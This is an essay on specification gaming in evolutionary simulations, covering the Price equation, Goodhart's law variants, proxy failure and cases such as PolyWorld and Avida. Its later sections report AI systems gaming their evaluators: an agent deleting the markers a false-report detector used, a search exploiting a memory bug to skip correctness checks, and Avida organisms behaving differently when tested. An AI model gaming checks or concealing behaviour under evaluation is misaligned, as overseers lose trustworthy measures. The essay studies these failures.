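# Specification gaming in evolutionary simulations: survival as fitness and predictions that make themselves true

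## How survival works as a measure of fitness, and why it can part from the goal

An evolutionary simulation is a computer program that copies some agents in a population with small random changes and deletes others, over many generations. The agents may be snippets of code, simulated robots or simulated animals. Engineers use these programs to find designs they could not work out by hand, and biologists use them to watch evolution happen faster than it can in any living population. In many simulations, survival determines which agents leave copies. Researchers therefore tend to assume that agents whose line lasts a thousand generations are good at whatever the designer had in mind, such as finding food or walking. This is often true, but sometimes surviving in the simulated world takes less ability than the designer supposed, or a different ability.

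For example, a simulated forager might occupy one square of a grid, carry a store of energy, and sense food up to a few squares away. Its genome, a short list of numbers, determines how it moves in response to what it senses. The program copied this genome from a parent and changed one number at random, which makes the forager turn towards food a little sooner than its parent did. Every step uses energy and every piece of food restores some. The program deletes the forager if it runs out of energy or meets one of the predators that patrol part of the grid. If its energy first rises past a fixed level, the program copies its genome, again with a small random change, and puts the offspring on a neighbouring square. Nobody grades the forager at any stage. If turning sooner brings in more food, foragers that turn sooner reproduce more often, and after some dozens of generations most of the population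 turns sooner.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, distinguishes two ways of building selection into a program like this. In the first, the researcher writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each agent and so decides which ones the program copies. The paper gives the example of a legged robot scored on how far it walks before it falls, and compares the method to horse breeding, where the breeder picks the fastest animals. In the second, the researcher writes no formula. Digital organisms compete for something scarce, such as processor time or memory, and those that live long enough to reproduce leave copies. The forager is selected in this second way, so its fitness is implicit. The two can also be mixed, as when a fitness function counts the time steps an agent stays alive and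 so makes survival an explicit score.

Under implicit fitness, survival matters only because an agent has to be alive to be copied. A forager that dies young after leaving three offspring contributes more to the next generation than one that lives for ten thousand steps without reaching the copying level. Traits therefore accumulate in the population when they raise the number of offspring that themselves survive, and a designer who charts lifetimes is tracking this only indirectly.

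The designer of the forager presumably has an intended goal, such as skill at finding food. The program never measures that skill. It acts on a proxy for it, here the number of surviving offspring, and the designer trusts that the two rise together. When an agent meets the stated objective without achieving the intended goal, researchers call it specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

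Krakovna and colleagues add that the flipped block is a success to someone testing a learning algorithm, since the algorithm found an efficient way to earn the reward, and that the fault lies in the specification. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from exploits to welcome discoveries and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. A forager that survives by sitting under a rock is gaming the specification if the designer wanted foraging, but a designer studying concealment would welcome the same behavior.

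### Counting copies

Whether survival served the goal in a given generation is something one can calculate. The tool is an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. In its simple form it assumes faithful copying, so that offspring have exactly their parent's value of the trait. Write g for the trait the designer wants and w for the number of surviving offspring an agent leaves. Then

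change in mean g = Cov(w, g) / mean w

where Cov(w, g) is the covariance of the two quantities across the parents: the mean of w times g, minus the mean of w times the mean of g. The derivation takes two lines. Each parent's trait value appears w times among the offspring, so the offspring mean is the sum of w × g divided by the sum of w. Subtract the parents' mean from that and the expression above is what remains.

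An example with five foragers shows how this works. Their skills are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the mean is 3. In one case, all five forage, the least skilled starves, and the most skilled leaves two offspring. In the other, the least skilled has a mutation that makes it hide in a corner where predators never go and a little food grows.

| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 | Mean skill of offspring |
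|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring when all forage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Offspring when the least skilled hides | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |

In both rows the five parents leave five offspring, so mean w is 1. When all forage, w × g averages 19/5, or 3.8. Subtracting the product of the means, 1 × 3, gives a covariance of 0.8, which equals the rise in mean skill. When the least skilled hides, w × g averages 12/5, or 2.4, so the covariance is −0.6 and mean skill falls by 0.6.

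A designer who counted the agents would find five before and five after in both cases, and so could not tell from population size which generation improved and which got worse. Computing the covariance requires measuring g for each parent without using w, and a designer who relies on survival has decided not to make that measurement.

Most simulations deliberately make copying imperfect. The full Price equation accounts for this with a second term, the average difference between offspring and parent, weighted by w. If mutation lowers offspring skill by 0.1 on average, the rise in the all-foraging case shrinks from 0.8 to 0.7. Where parents live on beside their offspring, as they do on the forager's grid, w must include the parent if it is still alive at the next count. The equation holds for any trait and any pattern of offspring, but it doesn't explain why the covariance is positive or negative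 in a particular world.

### Four ways for the proxy to fail

Explanations of why a measure can diverge from its goal usually start with Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once governments used them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures into four kinds. In their set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and keeps those states of the world in which M exceeds some threshold. They mention evolutionary selection as another form of the same pressure, where the states selected in one generation give rise to the likely states of the next. For the forager, G is skill and M is the number of surviving offspring.

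Regressional failure comes from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, the agents with the highest M have, on average, both high skill and good luck, so their skill is lower than their M. If skill and luck are normally distributed with equal variance, an agent two units above average on the proxy is on average only one unit above average in skill. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most basic of the four failures and as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest, because choosing the top scorers still raises skill, though more slowly. In Price's terms, the covariance is reduced but still positive. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. It treats this problem as the easiest of the four to overcome, because someone who knows how noisy the proxy is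 can discount high scores accordingly.

Whether that reassurance holds depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, M = G plus an error, and finds only a weak effect when the error is normal. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the proxy. The highest scorers then tend to do worse on the goal than those who score slightly lower. A simulation in which a lucky placement can give an agent hundreds of offspring may well have errors of this sort.

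Extremal failure occurs when selection carries the population into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The designer may have fitted too simple a relation to a narrow range of cases, so that terms too small to notice at first come to dominate. Or the world may follow a different rule beyond some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The hiding forager is an example of extremal failure. As long as every agent moved about and looked for food, more offspring meant more skill. Hiding lay outside that range of behaviour, and once a mutation produced it, the relation reversed, much as it did in PolyWorld, a simulated ecology of the 1990s whose agents came to live without looking for food. Discounting for noise would not have warned the designer that an agent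 might hide in the corner. *Embedded Agency* judges extremal failure harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be abrupt.

Causal failure requires an action that changes the relation between proxy and goal, which Manheim and Garrabrant take to be an action by the regulator. Suppose a designer notices that long-lived foragers tend to be skilled and adds food to the grid so that more of them live long. Lifetimes rise but skill does not, because the designer has changed the measure directly. Or suppose that a longer sensing range makes foragers both better at finding food and longer-lived, and the designer gives every agent the maximum range. All of them may improve, but the remaining differences in lifetime reflect mostly luck, so further selection on lifetime achieves little. The designer could make either mistake even with full knowledge of how lifetime and skill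 were related beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example that building enough windmills where the wind is strong changes the wind itself. Predictions that alter the outcomes they predict have the same structure.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which reports experiments on language models trained against a learned stand-in for human judgement, distinguishes less sharply between causal and regressional failure. It treats the causal kind as a generalisation of the regressional kind. For example, if long answers tend to be good only because informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better.

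Adversarial failure needs a second party with its own goals. The standard example is a possibly apocryphal story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant model the incentive as adding the regulator's proxy to the agent's existing goal, and the agent then looks for the easiest way to raise the sum. They also describe a case without incentives, in which an agent that knows the regulator's measure acts so that the regulator's own selection serves the agent's goals.

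A forager whose genome is a dozen numbers has no goals, so it cannot produce adversarial failure in the strict sense. It can produce the other three kinds, because regressional and extremal failure need only selection, and causal failure needs an action with consequences, which a designer can supply. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, also count these three as possible with agents that are passive objects of selection. They argue that causal and adversarial failure are functionally equivalent and differ only in the mechanism that pushes the proxy up. This argument has some merit. If the hider's safety in its corner leaves the predators to eat the foragers of skill 2 and 3, its behaviour has changed the value of foraging for everyone else, and the resulting population looks just as it would if the hider had planned it. Words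 like "cheat" and "exploit" are convenient for such cases, but they describe the result and not what went on inside the agent.

### Luck and the charge of tautology

In a simulation with implicit fitness, the noise in regressional failure is part of the fitness measure itself. Suppose two foragers with identical genomes start life on neighbouring squares. A predator happens to appear beside one and kills it before it reproduces, while the other leaves four offspring. Their realised fitness, the number of offspring each actually left, differs by four, even though they have the same expected fitness, which is the average number each would leave if its life were replayed many times with new random events.

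In small populations, this kind of luck can easily look like selection. Suppose skill makes no difference to the five foragers, and the program fills each of the five places in the next generation by copying a parent drawn at random. Mean skill would reach 3.8 or higher, a rise at least as large as the one in the all-foraging case, in 432 of the 3,125 equally likely outcomes, or about one time in seven. It would fall to 2.4 or lower about 22 percent of the time. With 500 foragers spread evenly over the same five skill levels, the standard deviation of these chance changes is only 0.06, so chance no longer plausibly explains a change of 0.6.

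A hider passes its advantage on to its offspring, which a lucky forager cannot do. After one generation the population has skills 1, 1, 1, 4 and 5. If each hider again leaves three offspring and each forager one, the next generation has eleven agents with a mean skill of about 1.6.

The same distinction answers an old complaint by critics of evolutionary theory, that natural selection explains nothing. Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" sounds like a law of nature, but if the fittest are by definition those that survive, it means only that the survivors survive, which no observation could contradict.

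The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty gave the best-known reply in 1979. They proposed that fitness is a propensity, meaning an organism's disposition to leave a certain number of offspring in a given environment, much as solubility is salt's disposition to dissolve in water. Salt that never gets wet is still soluble. Similarly, if lightning kills one of two identical twins before it has children, the twins were still equally fit. On this account, "the fitter organism leaves more offspring" describes what tends to happen and may be false in a particular case. Treating the propensity as a simple average causes other problems. If one kind of agent always leaves one offspring while another leaves two in good seasons and none in bad ones, the averages can be equal, but a single bad season wipes out the second kind. The core of the reply still holds, because the propensity can be described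 by a whole distribution of outcomes instead.

The propensity is unusually easy to observe in simulations. A programmer can run the same genome through a thousand random worlds and record how the outcomes vary, which a biologist cannot do with a peacock. So the claim that an agent is fit, in Mills and Beatty's sense, can be tested and may turn out to be false.

The propensity account keeps evolutionary theory from being empty, but it is still a claim about offspring, so it doesn't bring survival any closer to the designer's goal. The hiding forager didn't succeed by luck. If its life were replayed a thousand times, it would leave about three offspring on average, compared with one for its most skilled rival. Its expected fitness is high even though its skill is 1. Designers can also create a tautology of their own. If they define a good agent as one that leaves copies, and then report that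 the simulation evolved good agents, their claim is true by definition. It has content only if "good" means something other than leaving copies, and then it may be false.

In a commentary on John and colleagues, the evolutionary biologist David Haig observes that fitness is known only after the fact and is not a proxy for anything else. Another commentator, Tuomas Pernu, argues that natural selection cannot itself suffer from a failing proxy, because it sets the terms of the competition but does not take part in it. Both seem right about nature, where nobody had an outcome in mind. But a simulation has a designer, and survival becomes a proxy once the designer wants it to produce skill.

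### Proxy failure in biology and institutions

John and colleagues argue that the many versions of Goodhart's law in different fields describe a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rat tails. Residents delivered tails by the thousand, tailless rats appeared in the streets, and some people farmed rats. In their terms, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. Failure means that the proxy diverges from the goal, perhaps only in part. Neither the regulator nor the agents need to be conscious, so these terms cover the forager as well as the rat bounty.

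On their account, a pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents, so that something drives it upward, and when the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do not equally serve the goal. Under these conditions the agents need no intentions, because random variation will eventually find the easiest way to raise the proxy, whatever that does to the goal. Regulators cannot easily give up proxies, because they cannot observe most goals directly, cannot foresee every consequence of what they reward, and have to rank their options, which pushes them towards a single number.

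Their biological cases resemble the simulated ones. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and newborns that fail to crawl to the pouch and attach themselves die. In 1920, one observer saw 18 newborn opossums reach a pouch with 13 teats. Speed in this race is a proxy for the health of the young. The newborns have exceptionally strong forearms, and the authors suggest that a weaker infant that puts its growth into its arms can beat a healthier one that develops evenly. In primates, a hormone that once signaled a viable embryo to the mother's body now comes from the embryo in enormous amounts. The authors interpret this as the result of embryos repeatedly producing more of the signal and mothers coming to require more.

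Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. Some signals are so closely tied physically to the quality they indicate that nothing can fake them. Selection on whoever sets the proxy can also limit failure, and this matters more for simulations. A firm that rewards its sales staff for useless telephone calls loses money and may go bankrupt, so firms whose proxies diverge badly from their goals tend to disappear or reform. John and colleagues expect failure to persist where no such selection acts on the regulator. The designer of an evolutionary simulation seems to be in that position. Nothing inside the program penalises a poor choice of survival criterion, so a population of hiders can carry on indefinitely unless somebody checks what has evolved.

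The general theory is a synthesis of examples from many fields. The authors say that the link they propose between complexity and failure still needs rigorous testing, and that they do not know what a formal model of the unified mechanism would look like. For evolutionary simulations, the theory is best taken as a reason to expect problems and a guide to where they may come from, but it does not estimate how often they occur.

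The journal published the article with twenty commentaries, and several of them dispute whether the examples are failures at all. The ecologist Peter Nonacs discusses the peacock's tail, which can grow larger over generations because peahens prefer large tails, even at a cost to the birds' health. The tail is a bad proxy if the peahen's goal is healthy sons, but Nonacs argues that her evolutionary goal is grandchildren, which a son with a splendid tail will provide. He argues that the marsupial case is not a failure either, since the newborn and the mother are one animal at two ages, and selection will settle on the best balance between winning a teat and living to breed. In their response, John and colleagues accept this reading as valid and deny that any goal is the correct one, since failure is always relative to a particular choice of regulator, goal and agent. Their concession means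 that biology alone cannot settle whether a proxy has failed in nature. Simulations avoid this problem to the extent that the designer wrote down the intended goal beforehand. If nobody did, different people can later describe the same surprising result as a failure or a discovery.

The psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols writes that goals like justice or safety are too abstract for any measure to capture, so the proxy's flaws come from the goal itself. The authors think this goes too far, and for a forager it does, since one can test food-finding directly. His argument is stronger against simulations meant to evolve "intelligence" or "cooperation". Jonathan Bartlett objects that selection can remove bad proxies or keep good ones but cannot create either. Similarly, the forager's hiding behaviour came from mutation and from a grid with a safe corner in it, and selection then multiplied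 that behaviour.

Keith Harris points out that costly signals tend to remain informative in evolutionary models that hold the cost of producing them fixed, but should be expected to inflate in a model that lets selection lower that cost. A designer who tries to stop hiding by charging energy for every idle step faces the same problem, because the charge works only as long as no mutation reduces it.

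Jakob Kapeller and colleagues raise what may be the most practical objection, that many proxies are bad from the start because they overlap too little with the goal, and no feedback has made them worse. John and colleagues respond by distinguishing open failure, where the proxy was poor for reasons unrelated to its use, from closed failure, where selecting on the proxy spoiled it. Relying more heavily on the proxy may still help with open failure, but it tends to make closed failure worse. The failure in the example of the five foragers is closed, because more skilled foragers had more offspring until a hiding mutant appeared and selection multiplied it. A designer could tell the two kinds of failure apart by measuring skill separately in an early generation and again in a late one, but not by looking only at the end.

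Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers, who study how people exploit loopholes in one another's requests, doubt that the difficulty of predicting consequences is the main trouble when people give goals to machines. An engineer who reads a formula automatically infers its purpose, as people do with any utterance, and so fails to notice that the formula specifies something else. The machine optimises the formula without inferring a purpose. John and colleagues are unsure whether this belongs in their theory, which they would prefer to limit to proxies expressed as a single number. Ullman and Bridgers give a rather convincing account of how a careful programmer comes to leave a safe corner on the grid.

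## First-hand reports of evolved agents that met the measure and missed the goal

### PolyWorld and the well-fed newborn

Larry Yaeger of Apple Computer wrote PolyWorld, a simulated ecology whose agents came to live without looking for food. The agents move on a flat plane where food grows at random places. Each has a small neural network that receives a strip of coloured pixels, rendered from where the agent stands, and controls seven behaviours: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, changing the width of the field of view, and brightening or dimming patches on the body. A genome sets the network's layout and the agent's size, strength, top speed and lifespan. Yaeger's goal, listed as the first motivation in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, was to find out whether complex survival strategies can emerge without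 anyone programming them in.

Nobody wrote a score for such strategies, though PolyWorld did use one at the start of a run. Random agents often die faster than they breed. Whenever their number fell below a set minimum, the program made a new agent, sometimes at random and sometimes by crossing two from a table of the fittest so far. Fitness was an improvised sum of credits for eating, mating, living a full lifespan, dying with energy in reserve and simply moving. Once births alone kept the population going, the program stopped making agents, and survival became the only criterion. Yaeger calls such a population successful, but the word describes only persistence, and the agents may do nothing that an observer would call complex.

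Every behaviour, neuron and connection between neurons in PolyWorld uses energy. Agents hold energy in two stores, which eating fills and activity drains. An attack drains only the first store, health energy, and an agent dies when that reaches zero. The program then turns the body into a piece of food worth whatever remains in the second store, so a predator has something to eat after a kill. Mating requires two overlapping agents whose mating neurons are both active above a threshold, but a fight needs only one agent to start it.

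In the early version of Polyworld, parents used no energy on a birth beyond the effort of mating, and the program gave each newborn a good supply of energy. Yaeger's captions to *Polyworld Movies*, a collection of videos, describe agents that stayed where they were and mated with their neighbours, killed them and ate them. Yaeger nicknamed them "indolent cannibals". For a while no other kind of population evolved, and Yaeger began to worry.

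Some invented figures show why this worked. Suppose the program gives a newborn 50 units of energy, and the two parents together use 10 units to mate, kill the child and eat it. The pair gains 40 units from each child they eat, and they are still side by side, so they can start again. An agent that leaves to look for food uses energy with every step and may find nothing. Some of the young must have escaped, since the colonies lasted, but the rest supplied their parents with energy that the program had created from nothing.

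Yaeger then made parents supply the newborn's energy from their own. A gene set the fraction of its remaining energy that each parent gave at birth, and the newborn started with the sum of the two contributions. If each parent in the example gives 25 units, eating the child returns at most those 50, and the pair ends 10 units down because each also spends 5 on the effort. A parent that eats the child alone still gains 20 units, while its partner loses 30. Individual agents could therefore still gain by eating the young, but a whole colony could no longer live on them. Yaeger reports that clusters and moving swarms still appeared after the change, but the static colonies never did again.

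Yaeger's accounts differ on how much the free energy mattered. The captions describe children as an excellent energy source. In *PolyWorld*, a talk in the Ars Electronica festival archive, Yaeger says that "cannibal" is something of a misnomer, because the main reason for the colonies was the ready supply of mates. The effect of the new rule is compatible with both accounts. Agents kept clustering, which still gave them mates, but without free food they were no longer immobile. The link between free food and immobility is inferred from a before-and-after comparison, since Yaeger reports no pair of runs that differed only in the energy rule. With some 300 agents, 500 generations took about a week to run.

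### Joggers, edge runners and dervishes

The cannibals are a fairly clear case of specification gaming. Yaeger describes PolyWorld as, in one respect, an energy-balancing problem, and the early rule, a programming mistake that Yaeger later corrected, let agents avoid the balancing. Other early populations also settled on very simple habits, but it is harder to identify a mistake they exploited.

The first population to sustain itself consisted of "joggers", which ran straight ahead at full speed with their neurons for eating and mating always on. Their world had no barriers, its opposite edges joined up, and it held plenty of food and potential mates, so an agent running in a straight line bumped into both often enough. In terms of the Price equation, skill at seeking food probably had almost no covariance with number of offspring there. The joggers gained nothing from a faulty rule and seem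 a fair solution to an undemanding world, so a designer disappointed by them would have to make the world harder.

"Edge runners" spent their lives circling the edge of the world. This works only if many agents do it, because those that die become food for those behind, and a runner can meet mates by moving slightly faster or slower than the rest, turning round, or stopping. In one run, a mutation produced agents that ran for most of their lives and stopped near the end, when they had three or four offspring in quick succession with passing runners.

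Edge running was a legitimate solution, but its takeover was partly an artefact of PolyWorld's maximum population. Yaeger notes that the edge runners bred fast enough to reach this limit, which helped them take over by preventing agents with other habits from reproducing. When an agent died, the most frequent maters were presumably the most likely to fill its place. Such a limit keeps a simulation within its computer's capacity, but here it also favoured whichever agents filled the world first.

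In another world the edges were open, like those of a table top, and an agent that ran over one died at once. The "dervishes" that evolved there turned in fairly tight circles all their lives. Circling keeps an agent that starts well inside the edge away from it, and still covers enough ground to find food and mates. The world required nothing more, so this too was a fair solution. But if a designer had built this world to evolve agents that see danger and avoid it, their survival would not have proved that they could, because circling works just as well for a blind agent.

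Agents evolved better foraging in harder worlds. In one, all the food appeared in one quarter of the plane for a short time and then moved to the next quarter. The agents ignored it at first, but over the generations they evolved to reach each new patch fairly quickly. In another, barriers divided part of the plane and most of the food lay in one large patch. Unevolved agents always died out there, while evolving populations learned to stay near the large patch and later to use a smaller one behind the barriers. Persistence here was decent evidence of foraging, because a population that did not forage could not persist.

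Yaeger also did one small set of runs that scored and selected agents for neural complexity, an information-theoretic measure of activity in their networks. Complexity rose to roughly three times the highest level in the barrier runs, but the agents never paid much attention to food. Natural selection had not done well in this difficult world either, so the comparison is slightly unfair to selection by score. Still, the complexity that evolved did not visibly help the agents, and Yaeger concluded that not all neural complexity is useful.

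### Avida and the organisms that stopped replicating

*Avida* (Ofria and Wilke, 2004) describes a platform for experiments with evolving computer programs. Each program, or digital organism, is a list of instructions that copies itself, with occasional mutations. The population has a fixed maximum size, so a newborn replaces an existing organism and faster replicators spread. The environment supplies numbers, and an organism that outputs the correct result of certain operations on them, such as a logical comparison, earns a larger share of processor time for itself and its offspring. Performing these operations, called tasks, therefore lets an organism copy itself sooner.

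Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, wanted to stop this kind of improvement. According to Lehman, Ofria and colleagues, he was studying evolution under high mutation rates. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001), which Ofria wrote with Claus Wilke and others, found that selection then acts on an organism together with the cloud of mutants around it. A program that copies itself quickly but usually breaks when it mutates can lose to a slower one whose mutants still work. An organism could therefore gain an advantage by performing tasks or by becoming robust to mutation. Ofria wanted to hold task performance constant so that he could study robustness.

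He set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate alone in a test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest in the population. This should have prevented replication rates from ever rising. They stayed level at first, but then began to climb.

Ofria eventually found the cause. The test environment always presented the same numbers, while organisms in the main population received varying ones. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test numbers. The system deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so an organism that produced no copies passed. Back in the main population, it received other numbers, performed its tasks and replicated quickly.

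A filter that also deleted sterile mutants would have removed these organisms. It would not have removed any that kept copying at the parent's speed during the test and only skipped the tasks, which an earlier account suggests may be what happened. In a 2005 Discover article by the science writer Carl Zimmer, who interviewed Ofria, the organisms stopped processing numbers when they recognised a test. Ofria summed up their behaviour as "Let's play dead". In both accounts the organisms responded to the test inputs, and with either response they would have passed the original filter.

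Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as those in the main population, so that organisms could not use them to detect a test. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Some organisms had evolved to use the random inputs to perform their tasks only part of the time. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a task half the time and so has a 50 percent chance of passing the test.

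At first sight this looks like a poor bargain, since half of these mutants die and the survivors collect the reward only half the time. It pays because the system tests an organism once, when a mutation arises, and leaves its exact copies alone. Suppose an ordinary organism leaves one copy per generation on average, and performing the task adds b further copies. A mutant performs it with probability p on each occasion, including the single test run, so it passes with probability 1 − p. If its line then copies itself exactly for n generations, then

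expected descendants per mutant = (1 − p) × (1 + pb)ⁿ

An ordinary organism would have one descendant over the same period. If the task doubles the number of copies, b is 1.

| Generations after the test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never performs the task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Performs it half the time | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 28.8 |
| Always performs it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mutant that acts half the time is behind after one generation, ahead after two and far ahead after ten, because its loss happens once and its benefit compounds. A smaller reward only delays this. If the task adds a tenth of a copy per generation, the mutant's line overtakes ordinary organisms after 15 generations.

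The ideal frequency depends on n, the number of generations between tests. With b equal to 1, the expression is largest when p = (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is one half only when n is 3 and rises to four fifths when n is 9. Frequent mutation lowers the ideal frequency, because more of the offspring carry something new and face the test again. If every copy had to pass against the ordinary replication rate, acting at random would help only where the task more than doubled the number of copies. The calculation leaves out harmful mutations and competition for space, so it explains why the behaviour could spread but doesn't predict how often the organisms in Avida performed their tasks.

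The fix that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism that had passed the test by luck could no longer use its advantage, because the system now measured replication outside the test.

The experiment had taken place by the spring of 2005, but its date is uncertain by a few years. *Discover*, in May 2005, places it "not long ago". Muehlhauser, writing in 2021 in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, dates it to about twenty years earlier, having traced the reference in Lehman and colleagues to the 2001 paper on high mutation rates. *Discover* describes the experiment as an attempt to see what would happen if organisms could not adapt, and does not mention mutational robustness. This difference in the stated aim may come from the magazine simplifying a technical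 purpose, or from memory.

Muehlhauser presents the case as a real example of a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that behaves well in a controlled setting and differently after release. The outward behaviour matches, but Bostrom's argument concerns a system that works out that good behaviour will get it released, and the organisms in Avida did no such reasoning. Ofria's filter deleted the mutants that revealed their speed and kept the ones that happened not to. The case shows that selection against a visible trait can produce concealment in programs with no foresight.

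In a later book chapter, also titled *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke recall another case in which Avida's organisms met a measure in an unwelcome way. The input numbers were originally 16 bits long, which allows only 65,536 values, and organisms soon evolved to guess answers at random because guessing often took less time than computing. Switching to 32-bit inputs, which allow over four billion values, ended the guessing. Ofria and Wilke write that test environments work remarkably well in most circumstances but differ from the main population in two ways. They do not properly reproduce scarce resources, and they run one organism at a time, so they miss any interaction between organisms.

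### Regular patterns, game bugs and falling towers

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune also introduced a regularity by accident, as Ofria had with his constant inputs, in an experiment that Lehman and colleagues retell. They were evolving neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. To stop evolution from building the answer into the genome, they changed which objects were edible in every generation. Some networks scored very well with hardly any connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experimenters had always presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could alternate between eating and skipping by reversing its last reward, without identifying anything. They solved the problem by randomizing the order.

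This kind of regularity is hard to notice because it doesn't affect an agent that works as intended. A network that had learned to tell apples from mushrooms would score the same whether or not the two alternated. The order matters only once some other network uses it, and by then that network's score is already high.

Other agents exploited bugs in the programs that simulated their environments. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved players for the Atari game Q\*bert, in which a character hops about on a pyramid of platforms. One player lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it and collected the points for killing the enemy. Because of a bug, the game did not count the player's own death as a lost life, so the player could repeat this until the time limit. Retellings sometimes combine this with a second bug that yielded more points. When a player completed the first level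 in a particular way, the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the player accumulated points as it wandered about, which raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated animals made of jointed blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the population evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of them adding a somersault to travel further. This required no bug in the simulation. When a tower pivots on its base and lands flat, its centre moves sideways by half its height, so taller towers scored better. Sims then let each creature settle before the scoring began, which removed the energy stored in its starting posture.

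Peter Krcah, who later bred creatures to jump, found that fixing one flaw in a measure can introduce another. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced small creatures that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but a few produced tall towers that scored well standing still. He then scored how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better, which looked like a breakthrough until Krcah watched them move. They were long poles with a heavy head that kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot into the air.

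Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant to the real world, even though its physics has no bugs. They see the underlying problem as a designer's false assumption, which is just as likely outside a simulation. For example, someone who asks a system to optimise traffic may assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. Sims's towers support their view, because his simulated gravity worked correctly and he had not considered what it would do to a tall creature at the start of a trial.

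### Evolved programs and faulty evaluators

When computer programs evolve, another program usually grades them, and it may run on the same machine. GenProg, an early system for repairing faulty software by evolution, scored candidate repairs by the number of tests they passed. Lehman and colleagues report three results. Asked to repair a sorting program, GenProg produced one that always returned an empty list. This passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched target files, and one candidate deleted the files, which gave every candidate a perfect score. When the score limited processor use, some programs evolved to sleep forever.

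Language models have made this kind of search far more powerful because they can propose sensible changes to a program, while older systems changed it blindly. The evaluators have remained a weak point. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to speed up the small programs that run on graphics processors. Outside users soon found that some of the reported gains were not real. Sakana AI acknowledged that the search had found a memory bug in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct results.

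The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described later in 2025, evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. In one experiment, the researchers scored agents on whether they avoided falsely reporting that they had used their tools. One agent reached a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on to find false reports.

In November 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao described a similar difficulty with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models. One geometry problem required equal distances between points, and the checking program accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision. The search placed many of the points almost on top of each other, which made the differences between the distances too small for the checker to detect. Tao reported that designing checkers without such loopholes took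 considerable human effort.

These cases support the argument Krakovna and colleagues made in 2020 that a stronger search is more likely to find an intricate exploit allowed by a small mistake in the specification. A weak search may never find it, and so may end up closer to what the designer wanted. If that is right, an evaluator that worked well for years can become inadequate without anyone changing it. Researchers also learned of these cases differently from the older ones. Sims's towers appeared in print as part of the history of a successful project, while Sakana AI had announced its speed-ups as results before outsiders ran the code.

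### Thirty-two stories out of ninety

Most of the older cases come from Lehman and colleagues, who asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists. They received over 90 and published 32, from more than 50 researchers, in what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The editors describe these first-hand accounts as fact-checked. Most such stories had previously circulated only by word of mouth.

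The collection is strong evidence that these failures happen and of how they happen. The accounts usually identify the fault, and in many cases the experimenter removed it and the behaviour went away. Ellefsen and his colleagues in effect tested their explanation when they randomised the order of food and poison, and Yaeger's charge on parents in PolyWorld did something similar. Individual details, such as exactly what an organism did when it recognised a test, are less reliable, as the two versions of Ofria's experiment show.

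The collection can't be used to estimate how often evolution games a measure, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Ninety reports might come from 900 experiments or from 90,000. The editors also chose stories for their interest, and not all 32 are about gaming. Two of the four groups of stories cover solutions that were better than expected and resemblances to living things. Lehman and colleagues write that digital evolution probably surprises people most often through a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected. This is an informed opinion, and it doesn't address how common surprises are.

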